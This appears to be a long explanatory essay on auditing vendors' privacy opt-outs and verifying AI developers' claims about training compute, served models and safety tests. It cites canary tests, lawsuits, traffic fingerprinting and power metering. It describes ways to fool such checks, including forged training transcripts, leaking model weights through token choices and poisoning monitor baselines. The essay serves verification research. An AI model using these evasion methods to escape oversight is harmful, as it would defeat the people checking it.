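If the vendor kept its promise, the random choice of which string to plant had no effect on the model. However the model ranks the N strings, each had the same 1/N chance of being the planted one. The planted string therefore ranks among the first r with probability r/N, so a rank of r gives a p-value of r/N. Ranking first among 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.001, meaning that luck alone would produce this result about once in a thousand tests. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) proves this without assuming anything about how the model works or what else it was trained on.

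The tester still has to report every attempt, because someone who tries the same canary on 20 models has up to a 2% chance of seeing it rank first at least once by luck.

The fresh account matters because many chatbots remember earlier conversations. If the product inserts the string into the prompt, the model will assign it a high probability without having trained on it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, gives the same warning about its own canary, which it calls "a tripwire, not a contamination test". The canary has 28 characters from an alphabet of 16, so random text would match it at a given position with a probability of about 2 in 10³⁴. A match rules out coincidence, but it shows only that the text reached the model's training data or its context.

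### Why a clean result is weak evidence

A vendor can train on the planted string without the model memorising it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured how often a passage must be repeated for a model to memorise it. They trained language models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and randomly assigned each extra passage to be inserted between 0 and 256 times.

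Whether the models memorised a text depended largely on how often it appeared relative to the size of the training set. For Wikipedia passages, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens showed a statistically clear drop in loss after four copies. On a stricter measure, based on whether the model could reproduce the passage, the effect took 16 copies to appear.

Commercial models train on far more text. Wei and colleagues put the training set of Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, 150 times the size of their smaller one. If only relative frequency mattered, four copies in the experiment would correspond to 600 in Llama 3's training set. The true number is probably lower, because larger models memorise more readily, but a string typed once into a chat is still unlikely to be memorised.

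Memorisation also depends on when the passages appear in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only in the first quarter, the finished model hadn't memorised them. Inserting them only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than spreading them throughout. The tester doesn't know when in training the vendor uses chats, or whether it first removes duplicates, filters out odd-looking strings or rewrites the conversations.

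One remedy is to plant sequences in the text that could reveal whether a model was trained on it. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) tested this for authors who suspect that a company is training on their work. It found that these sequences can make detection possible even in a model that wouldn't naturally memorise enough of the surrounding document.

The tester can also plant many canaries and combine their ranks. Suppose there are 20 opted-out accounts, each with its own random draw. If the vendor is honest, each canary has an even chance of ranking in the top half of its list, so about ten should. If 17 do, the p-value is 0.0013, even if none ranks near first.

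The tester can also make a negative result more informative by planting canaries in the same way in a second group of accounts with training left on. If those canaries rank high and the ones from opted-out accounts don't, the method evidently works on this vendor's models and the setting seems to make a difference. If neither group's canaries rank high, the tester has learned almost nothing. No one appears to have published such a comparison for a commercial chatbot.

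### Texts that nobody drew at random

Most people who suspect a vendor of training on their data want to check something they have already written, such as a diary entry they once pasted into a chat. Researchers have developed many methods for testing whether a model was trained on a given text, known as membership inference. In the simplest, the tester concludes that it was if the model's loss (its prediction error) on the text is unusually low.

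Zhang and colleagues argue that no such method can prove its case against a commercial model. A convincing accusation needs a known false positive rate, which is the probability that the method would accuse the vendor even if the model had never seen the text. Measuring it directly would mean training the model again many times without the text, and an outsider has neither the data nor the money. The substitutes that researchers have tried all have faults:

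- **Comparing with newer texts.** Texts written after the vendor collected its data can't be in the training set, but they also mention newer events and use different words. The model may find the older text more probable for that reason alone.
- **Comparing with texts from just after the cut-off date.** These are more similar, but the method covers only texts from just before that date, and vendors' cut-off dates aren't always accurate.
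- **Comparing with unpublished drafts.** Publication changes the rest of the internet. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a list and could as easily have published a book about Leo Osborne. A model that had never read the novels would still find "Harry Potter" more probable, because it would have read about them elsewhere.

A canary made of random digits avoids these objections. The alternative strings are generated the same way as the planted one, so they differ from it only by chance. Nobody reviews or quotes a meaningless string of digits in a private chat, so it shouldn't influence anything else the model is trained on. The test's false positive rate is therefore known without retraining the model.

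Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that methods which correctly identified a training example often also wrongly flagged similar examples that the model had not been trained on. They point out that a company accused of training on someone's data could demonstrate this in court to discredit the auditor.

More recent results suggest that the methods are weak as well as hard to calibrate. Researchers usually score them by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random unused one, so guessing scores 0.5. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested a computationally intensive method that trains many additional models for comparison. Under typical training conditions, its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size.

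In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that need less computation, including one that members of the same team had published in 2023. For a fair comparison, they used models saved partway through training. The models' developers had shuffled the training data beforehand, so the texts already used and those still to come differed only by chance. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, the AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

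Earlier successes at detecting training texts on a popular test set came largely from differences between old and new texts. Wang and colleagues cite a simple word-counting program that never consulted the model, yet identified 94.7% of the set's supposed training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, far better than the best published method. The result of running a "was my text used?" tool on an old diary entry is therefore very weak evidence.

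### When the vendor trains on feedback

Vendors can also use chats for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that score well. Users' ratings can help set the scores. This training changes how a model behaves more than which facts it memorizes, so an ordinary canary may not reveal it.

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, a study from Google, plant a habit instead of a string. The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker, asks the chatbot to add an odd flourish when it sees the marker, such as a particular run of emojis, and rates the responses that do so more highly. If the vendor trains on the documents, later models should be slightly more inclined to produce the flourish whenever the marker appears. The auditor measures this as

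s = average of [log p(flourish | document with marker) − log p(flourish | same document without it)].

For each of two sets of documents, the researchers trained 100 models, half with the documents and half without. The planted conversations made up 1% of the training data. With the threshold set to wrongly flag about 10% of the models trained without the documents, the test correctly flagged 67% of the models trained with the first set and 60% of those trained with the second.

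These rates would be a poor basis for an accusation. When half of the cases involve misuse, as in the experiment, 87% of the accusations on the first set are correct. If only one vendor in 20 broke its promise, about 26% would be correct. The researchers call their work a feasibility study and treat the score as statistical evidence of influence, not as proof of misuse.

The threshold is also a problem, because it came from 50 models that the researchers knew had not been trained on the marked text. An auditor of a real chatbot has no untrained copy of this kind to compare it with, a difficulty Zhang and colleagues identified. Choosing the marker and the flourish at random from a long list, then ranking the real pair among the alternatives, should solve this in principle, but the study didn't test it.

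It is also hard for an auditor's conversations to make up 1% of the training set. Chen and colleagues note that published training sets of this kind contained about 31,000 and 144,000 conversations, so the auditor would need 310 to 1,440 conversations in the set. The vendor would have to select them for training, and a service with hundreds of millions of users has far more conversations than it needs. The test also requires the probabilities of individual tokens, which OpenAI and Google provide to programmers for some models but could withdraw.

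The study's innocent models were still trained on the questions, responses and ratings, but not the documents. An auditor would have to adapt the method to check a setting that is meant to prevent all training. Some vendors treat a rating as permission to use the whole conversation, so the auditor should read the terms before rating anything.

### Paired accounts and access requests

A promise not to keep a history is easier to test than a promise not to train, because the product may repeat what it has stored. The tester opens two new accounts, turns history off in one, and tells the chatbot in each an unusual fact, such as the name of an invented pet. A week later, the tester starts a new conversation in each account and asks about pets. If the chatbot remembers the name in the account with history off, the setting has failed. If it remembers the name only in the other account, the setting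 controls what the chatbot uses, but the vendor may still have stored both conversations. Similarly, in the hidden-learning experiment on photographs, a server's normal responses gave no sign of what it had kept.

Pairs of accounts can also show whether a chatbot's website shares conversations with other companies. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) examined 42 such sites in May 2026, using a browser that recorded outgoing data and the user action that triggered each transmission. Their prompts included a request for a dentist in a named neighbourhood. Other companies' tracking programs received the conversation's title on 21 sites and the exact prompt on nine.

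The titles leaked because chatbots usually name each conversation after its subject, and trackers routinely collect page titles. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked conversation content, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address. The researchers accepted all cookie requests and left the privacy settings unchanged, so their results don't show that any opt-out failed. Repeating the sessions with every opt-out on would test whether the opt-outs stop the leaks.

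European and Californian law give people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A user can test whether a vendor deletes chats by typing a canary (a unique phrase) into a chat, deleting the chat, waiting until the vendor's stated deletion period has passed, and then requesting the data. If the canary is in the copy, the vendor didn't delete it on time.

A reply without the canary is again weaker evidence, because the vendor writes it. The vendor may search only the systems connected to the account, or leave out data that it says it can't link to the person asking. *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (Liu, Iqbal and Saxena, 2022) cites earlier research in which online services often ignored such requests or answered late, and other studies in which weak identity checks let strangers obtain a user's data.

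### Evidence from advertising opt-outs

Liu and colleagues' experiment applies an elaborate version of the paired test to advertising. Many websites auction their advertising space inside the visitor's browser, where a tester can read the bids. Advertisers usually pay more for people they know something about. If they bid more for someone who has opted out, they may still be using that person's data.

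The researchers created 16 browser profiles, each with a history of visits to 50 websites on one subject, such as health or sport, and one profile with no history. They ran these from Germany and California on websites that used one of four common brands of consent banner. Each profile opted out on its first visit to a site and collected bids on the next eight. Other runs opted in, for comparison. These are the results for one of the brands, Cookiebot, with the bids given as prices per thousand views:

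| | Germany, opted out | Germany, opted in | California, opted out | California, opted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid, empty profile | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Average bids, 16 profiles with interests | 0.35–0.38 | 0.31–0.39 | 0.32–0.38 | 0.28–0.38 |
| Average number of identifier exchanges | 1 | 27 | 11 | 11 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that in most cases the advertisers didn't comply with the law. The bids are weak evidence for this. Opting out made no statistically significant difference to them, but in California even the profiles that had opted in didn't consistently attract higher bids than the empty one. Bids that barely differ between known and unknown visitors can't show much about whether an opt-out works.

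The last row is more convincing. It shows how often advertisers passed each other their identifiers for the same visitor, which helps them combine what they know. Opting out almost ended this in Germany but made no difference on average in California. The results also varied between banner brands. With Didomi's banners, for instance, opting out significantly changed the bids in California.

*PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) compared the privacy policies of 998 websites with the cookies the sites set, using measurements made from California in mid-2025. The settings it tested included Global Privacy Control, a signal that a browser sends to tell every site not to sell or share the visitor's data. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to honour the signal.

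On the covered sites, the signal reduced tracking cookies by 55%. But of the sites that claimed in their policies to honour it, 39% set just as many advertising cookies as before, and 47% did not reduce advertising cookies from other companies.

Dawoud and colleagues stress that these patterns alone don't prove that anyone broke the law. A site can set a cookie without selling the data connected with it, and any sale would happen on servers the researchers couldn't see. They also cite a study in which researchers completed the full opt-out process on 330 websites and nearly 30% of the requests failed. These results give good reason not to assume that an opt-out works, but they don't show how often the training settings of AI services fail, because chatbot vendors have different systems and incentives.

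### Google's Web & App Activity setting

A lawsuit can uncover vendor records that outside tests cannot. In *Rodriguez v. Google*, users sued over Web & App Activity, a setting in their Google accounts, and a supplementary option that covered "activity from sites, apps, and devices that use Google services". On a Google page, users could choose which settings would save data in their Google Account. People who turned the supplementary option off could easily conclude that Google would stop collecting this activity.

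Switching the setting off didn't stop apps from sending data to Google, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Many apps by other companies contain Google's analytics software, which the users' technical expert found in 60% of the top apps. The software automatically sent Google the user's interactions with advertisements and certain identifiers, whatever the setting. According to Google, its systems then checked the setting. If it was off, they stored the data under a random identifier, separately from anything that named the account, and company policy forbade employees to join the two sets of records.

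An interception proxy might have revealed that the apps were still sending data to Google, which Google didn't deny collecting. But no recording made outside Google could have shown how the company stored and used the data. A copy of a user's account data might also have left it out, since Google deliberately kept it separate from the account.

Google argued that users had consented. It said that the setting controlled only whether Google saved activity to a person's account, that its privacy policy explained the rest, and that the remaining data was used for harmless record-keeping, not personalised advertising. The court found the wording ambiguous and let the case go to trial. The court cited an internal Google document, obtained through the lawsuit, that listed clicks on advertisements among the things the setting saves. A user who had read that description could reasonably have expected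 Google not to record such clicks with the setting off.

In September 2025, after three weeks of evidence, the jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and a related wrong, intrusion upon seclusion. It awarded $425,651,947 but no punitive damages, and rejected a claim under California's computer-access law. CBS News' *Google ordered to pay $425.7 million in damages* reports that the case covered about 98 million smartphones between July 2016 and September 2024, so the award was about $4 per phone. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial*, the users' lawyer told the jury that Google's own communications and surveys had described users as misled about their privacy. The jury's foreperson said afterwards that the consent language "should be a little more obvious".

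The users then asked the judge to stop the collection, make Google delete the data and any models built with them, and order it to give up $2.36 billion in profits. According to The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026), Google replied that a ban would "cripple" an analytics service used by millions of app developers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026), issued on 30 January, denied all these requests.

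The judge held in that order that collecting the data was not unlawful in itself, but that Google had broken the law by misrepresenting what it did and had since corrected the description. The page now states that "regardless of these settings", Google can collect and use data not associated with the user's account. The judge also refused Google's request to dissolve the group of plaintiffs, which would have cancelled the verdict.

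In effect, the court treated the problem as a vendor's failure to disclose clearly enough that it defined "off" narrowly. Google could fix that by changing the text without changing the setting. Someone who turns the setting off today sees a more accurate description of it but doesn't necessarily get more privacy.

Few users could check a setting through a lawsuit like this one. The lawyers who won the verdict had worked for five years without knowing whether they would be paid, which the judge cited when granting their "extraordinary" fee request, according to the Daily Journal. The *Frequently Asked Questions* on the official Google Web App Activity Lawsuit site says that the judgment with interest was $440,345,685.40 as of 2 March 2026, and that Google has asked the court to set it aside and may still appeal.

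### Healthline's opt-outs and OpenAI's deleted chats

Regulators can also compel companies to answer questions, and can start with evidence that anyone could collect. Healthline, a health-information website, offered visitors an opt-out from data sharing and claimed that its cookie banner could disable tracking. Dawoud and colleagues report that this claim was false, and that cookies and similar trackers kept passing on visitors' health-related browsing after they opted out. California's attorney general investigated and brought a case, which Healthline settled for $1.55 million in 2025, so no court ruled on the company's defence. In an earlier case, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million over undisclosed trackers and its failure to honour Global Privacy Control.

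These failures were partly visible in the browser, but OpenAI's users could not have detected what happened to the chats they deleted in 2025. ChatGPT normally removes deleted and temporary chats from OpenAI's servers within 30 days. But *The New York Times* and other publishers, which were suing the company for copyright infringement, argued that those chats might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep the records of ChatGPT's output that it would otherwise have deleted.

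Deleted chats still disappeared from the user's screen. People learned that OpenAI was keeping copies because the order was public and the company explained it in a statement that June. OpenAI said it was legally obliged to comply, that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, and that it was appealing. It stored the chats separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to access them. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or businesses whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data at all. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025.

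In this case, a court overrode a setting that had been described honestly. The same could happen to any vendor that stores chats and promises to delete them later. To comply with such an order, a service like Private Cloud Compute, whose software is designed not to store requests, would have to run different software and list it in its public log.

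## Checking what AI developers run on their computers

Someone who turns off an AI feature wants to know that a company's software has stopped doing something. Governments may want similar assurance from an AI developer, a company that trains or runs large AI models. A developer might promise that no training run exceeded an agreed amount of computing, that it has stopped serving a model it withdrew, or that it kept certain data out of training. The methods for testing a switch have counterparts for such claims:

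| Developer's claim | Closest test of a switch | Version for a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeded the limit | Watching memory and power use | Log the weights in the chips' memory and re-run parts of training |
| The developer has stopped serving a withdrawn model | Traffic capture | Record all traffic and re-run a sample of answers |
| Training left out certain data | Canaries | Re-run parts of training on the declared data |
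| The model in use passed a safety test | Remote attestation | Run the test inside a trusted execution environment |

Each test becomes harder in a data centre. Users own their phones and can open them, but here the developer being inspected owns the hardware and has access to every instrument attached to it. The inspector can't just copy everything, because the computers hold customers' conversations and model weights worth stealing. The developer may also have other computers it hasn't mentioned.

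A survey led by researchers at the American think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, breaks the problem down. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips for months at a time, and assumes that a government may be helping the developer to cheat. The developer first declares, confidentially, which computers it has and what it used them for. An inspector then has to establish four things:

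1. The declared work took place as described.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared computers did no other large-scale work.
4. No large undeclared computers exist.

### Snapshots of a training run

The most detailed early proposal for checking a limit on training is Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory, and the weights change with every step. A copy of them is therefore a trace of the run that produced them. The scheme works like this:

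1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage and logs a hash of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, known as checkpoints. The inspector receives only hashes of these.
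3. The inspector picks chips at random from a registry of owners, examines them for tampering and reads the logged hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
5. The two sides re-run short stretches of the transcript on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both trust and that has no outside connection. The same cluster checks whether the run obeyed the rules.

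The number of inspections is manageable for large runs. Suppose that a developer owns 100,000 chips as fast as NVIDIA's H100, and that the limit is about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That amount of work takes about 115,000 chip-days at full speed, so a developer that spread it over 30 days would need 3.8% of its chips. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one by the end. A randomly chosen chip therefore exposes the run with a probability of 0.038 × 0.95, or about 3.6%. An inspector who examines s chips misses the run with probability

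(1 − 0.036)^s,

which falls below 10% at 63 chips a month, or roughly 770 a year.

Only snapshots taken after the run has passed the limit can show a violation, so this calculation covers runs that go on to twice the limit. Lower limits are also much harder to enforce. The inspector would have to examine about 24,300 of the same developer's chips a year to catch a training run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

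The scheme depends on chips that can log their memory reliably, but many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already in use by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. The logging software also has to find the weights in memory, and it has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other work on the same chip, such as a climate simulation. Shavit concedes that some chips would have to be exempt until someone solves that problem.

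### Proving which data went into a model

Re-running the transcript is the least secure step. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so even an honest developer's training doesn't repeat exactly. Let A and B be two neighbouring checkpoints. The inspector starts from A, trains on the declared data, and arrives at B′. The stretch passes if

‖B − B′‖ < ε,

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is an allowance for rounding.

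This test comes from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to show who had trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to forge transcripts that passed. Forgery is harder to rule out in an inspection than in an ownership dispute, because the developer has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself. It could also split one long run into several short ones, each apparently starting from scratch. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from weights generated by an agreed random-number formula. The developer could also be required to log a hash of its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. It isn't clear how logging the data in advance would work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training.

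An authentic transcript would be much better evidence about training data than a canary. The trusted cluster could search the whole data set for a forbidden book, and not finding it would be evidence that the developer hadn't used it. A dishonest developer would leave the book out of the transcript, but the stretch of training that used it should then fail to reproduce. However, if the book affected one stretch in 1,000 and the inspector re-ran 20 at random, the chance of picking the right one would be 2%. A few pages among millions might also change the weights by less than the rounding allowance.

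Under Shavit's definition, a secure proof only has to catch transcripts that differ substantially from the true one. This works for checking a limit on computing, because a developer would have to change the transcript substantially to hide a huge run. It doesn't work for checking that one book was left out of the training data, because a small change could hide the book's use. Shavit's paper left open how to construct such a proof, and two years later Baker and colleagues still listed detecting forged transcripts among the unsolved problems.

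### Identifying the model behind an answer

A developer can't prove that it has deleted a withdrawn model, because the model's weights are a file that can be copied. But an inspector can test whether a particular answer came from the model the developer says replaced it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this by controlling the randomness in the model's choice of words.

To choose a token, a model gives each candidate i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T known as the temperature, and picks the candidate with the highest total:

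zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

The random numbers come from a seed. An inspector who knows the seed and has the declared model can repeat the calculation, then measure how far the total for the developer's token falls below the winner's. Suppose "ship" wins with a total of 2.30 and "boat" gets 2.29. If the developer's answer contains "boat", the gap of 0.01 could be a rounding difference. If it contains "train", which gets 0.80, the gap of 1.50 needs another explanation. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens.

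More than 98% of tokens matched exactly with the declared model and a shared seed. The method could distinguish a model from a compressed copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens (AUC above 0.999), so an entirely different model should be at least as easy to detect. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it, because a computer can process a finished answer all at once instead of one token at a time.

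A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model's weights, would give stronger evidence. But proving a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 41 days, judging by figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite.

The inspector still learns only about the sampled answers, so a developer could serve the new model to everyone the inspector knows about and the old one to a few favoured customers.

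### Recording all of a cluster's traffic

To close that gap, an inspector needs a record of everything the cluster sends, preferably one that doesn't reveal the contents. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a device to produce such a record. It would monitor every data link between the cluster and the outside world and hash the contents of all traffic in both directions. The developer would keep the data, and the inspector would receive only the hashes, whose arrival times both sides can record.

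The paper gives an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. One prompt produces an answer of 120 tokens, and the next produces 70. The first hash, h₁, then covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The remaining 40 tokens fall under h₂. If the inspector later challenges h₁, the check goes as follows:

1. The developer looks up which answers h₁ covers and sends both prompts, with the recorded answers, to a secure facility.
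2. The facility runs the declared model on the prompts.
3. It rebuilds the 150 packets from the results and hashes them.
4. If the new hash equals h₁, the cluster sent what the declared model would have produced.

A withdrawn model would normally choose different tokens, and even one different token changes the hash. But a rounding difference could also change the hash and make an honest developer fail. Unless the facility can repeat the computation exactly, it has to compare the recorded answer with the re-run and allow small differences, as Karvonen and colleagues do.

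The inspector needs to check only a sample, and the odds of catching a false record follow the same formula as the odds of catching rare uploads in a traffic capture. In the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting false records that made up 0.1% of the total, however much traffic there was. But the paper's example cluster of 100,000 chips produces 200 million tokens a second, and 0.1% of that is 200,000, enough for a withdrawn model to serve 4,000 people at once at 50 tokens a second each.

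The example cluster would send about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year. Hard drives to store that data would cost an estimated €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a data centre. The inspector would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes at one hash per packet, or about 1.3 petabytes at one hash per 150 packets. Cankaya and colleagues describe their storage figures as pessimistic. They report no measured error rates, because nobody has built the device. Their Python simulation of part of it handled 39 megabits a second, while the example cluster sends about 320,000 megabits a second. Existing hardware can rewrite traffic on single links at 100,000 megabits a second.

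The estimate leaves out a drawback of storing everything. The developer must keep its customers' conversations for as long as the agreement requires, or it can't answer an inspector's challenge, but users have an interest in having those conversations deleted. A service that deletes each request immediately, as Apple promises for Private Cloud Compute, could not be checked this way.

The design does more to protect the two parties' secrets from each other. If a hash covered a single token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover meaningful sequences of almost seven tokens within a month, and recommend at least ten tokens per message, or hashes that cover many packets. Glass splitters give each side a copy of the light signal, so each can check what the other's equipment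 does without having to trust the other's processors.

The developer might smuggle data out in ways that hashes don't reveal, such as through the timing of packets or the header fields it can set freely. The device therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields with random numbers. Both sides contribute to each number, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's.

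A developer can hide much more data in the model's answers. If the facility tolerates small deviations, the developer can send a signal by choosing between two nearly equally likely tokens, at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. Exactly repeatable computation would close this channel, and according to the paper, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for it.

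The device also checks only what leaves the cluster. It should expose a secretly trained model that starts answering customers, but not a hidden computation whose useful result is a single yes or no. Separate safeguards are needed to ensure that no data leaves by radio, over the power lines or on something an employee carries out. The paper does not cover undeclared computers.

### Metering the power

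Hidden work inside a declared cluster still uses electricity. A power meter at the wall can show that a laptop is busy, and a more sensitive instrument can show what kind of work an AI chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 five-second recordings of the current to one NVIDIA H200 chip and reports 97% accuracy in separating training from answering prompts and from work unrelated to AI.

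A developer could disguise training in a way the inspector hasn't anticipated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests a monitor that is given recordings of permitted work only and flags anything that looks different. The experiment used one H200 GPU, a small model and a coil clamped around the power cable. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

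This is a strong result for one chip, but the same false alarm rate across 100,000 chips would mean more than 11,000 alarms an hour. Someone could also sabotage the recordings of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor missed all the training in one run that shared the chip with permitted work, and it raised no extra false alarms that might have warned the inspector. Running some training openly as a test wouldn't have exposed the sabotage either, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of the openly run training.

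One meter for a whole building would be far simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre in which thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. A meter could detect this rhythm, and hiding it would be expensive. However, the result comes from a simulation, and the meter would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

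### Safety tests inside trusted hardware

A developer may also claim that a model passed a safety test. An attested audit, like the one Imamura proposes for secret source code, could confirm this by recording which model took the test. Bicakci describes earlier work of this kind and adapts it to research grants, where a signed record links the application's hash, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the score. For a safety test, the record would identify the test questions instead of the application. The developer does not have to reveal the weights, and the inspector can keep the questions secret if the developer can check that the audit outputs only a pass or fail.

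The record is useful only if customers receive the model that took the test, so the servers that answer customers need to attest that they run the same weights. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this type with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the technology as better suited to checks on a single chip than to a full training run, which may use thousands of chips. The developer also has unlimited physical access to its own chips, so it could use an attack like TEE.fail to forge the record.

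### Readiness, cost and tampering

The researchers behind these methods are mostly frank about how far they have got:

| Method | State of development, according to the source |
|---|---|
| Snapshots and re-run training | A high-level design with open problems (Shavit) |
| Re-running answers | Usable now for openly published models (Karvonen and colleagues) |
| Fingerprinting all traffic | A design that needs testing and attempts to break it (Cankaya and colleagues) |
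| Metering a chip's current | Tested on one chip (Kimpson) |
| Attested workloads | "Requires R&D" (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible with little preparation, but of unclear effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |

Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually combine six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to cover all four things an inspector has to establish. The technical layers may be less independent than claimed, since the taps and the sensors would both rely on trusted clusters to analyse their data. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

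Many of the reasons for doubt come from the paper itself. If the chips' security features proved as easy to break as those in the attacks on attestation, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors and taps avoid that expense, but precise checks might need one for every chip, or millions of devices. Each device could also be used for spying or sabotage, so the developer would want to examine its design, watch its manufacture and take some apart. Taps that monitor all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary networking hardware.

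*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven provide for on-site inspectors and only four for cryptographic proofs of training.

### Computers that nobody declared

A data centre is in some respects easier to check than a phone. A phone maker's software runs on millions of devices with different settings, while large AI clusters have few owners and stay in one place. Inspectors can walk through the building, count the chips and follow the cables. Cameras can record anyone removing equipment.

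Someone who has checked one phone doesn't need to care what the vendor's software does on other phones, but a developer's promise that no training run exceeded a limit covers every computer it can use. Even a perfect report on the declared computers doesn't show what ran on the rest. If inspections would catch 95% of violations on declared machines but searches would find only 20% of hidden clusters, the chance of detection is about 20%, because a violator will choose whichever option is less likely to be detected.

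A hidden cluster could be small. By Shavit's figures, 314 H100s running at full speed could complete a training run of about 10²⁵ operations in a year. Real training is less efficient, so a violator might need 1,000. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. To rule out such a cluster, a registry of chip owners would have to account for more than 99.9% of a single year's production.

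The best place to start a registry is the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so inspectors could count the chips there and follow each one to its owner. Random inspections would then confirm that the owners still had them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) treats tracking the location of AI computing as a policy goal in its own right. New chips could help by responding to servers in known places, because the response time limits how far away a chip can be.

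None of this accounts for chips that owners bought before the registry began. Inspectors would have to look for the buildings that house them, using satellite images, suppliers' records and tips from staff. A developer could build underground or under water, although Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and those companies' employees might reveal the project. Spreading a run over many small sites would make it harder to find from above but would involve more people who might reveal it.

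Undeclared computers are an even bigger problem for the promise to stop serving a withdrawn model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together, but answering prompts takes far fewer. Shavit notes that ordinary consumer graphics cards can run a finished model. Anyone who copied the weights before the withdrawal could keep running them on machines too small and too common for any registry to cover.

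## Audits of AI developers from the inside

Many of an AI developer's promises concern what its staff do. A company may state, for example, that a filter was active while employees used an unreleased model, or that it reported an incident on time. Inspectors could account for every chip the developer owns and still not know whether anyone there read the results of a safety test before releasing a model. To check such promises, someone has to read the company's records and question the people involved.

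An outsider can show that a released model helps with cyberattacks, but not whether the company knew this before the release. An auditor with inside access can look up when the company tested the model, which version it tested, and who approved the release despite the result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing AI developers from the inside. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they may benefit if audits become common. The paper's main warning is that an accurate finding about one system may not hold for the whole company. A developer has many models at once, including unreleased ones with fewer safeguards, and the auditor may see only those that behave best. A company can also change a system's filters or give it new tools after the audit without changing the model. Two components that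 are safe separately may be unsafe together. Strong protections on a public service are little evidence that the company guards its model weights well.

### Four levels of assurance

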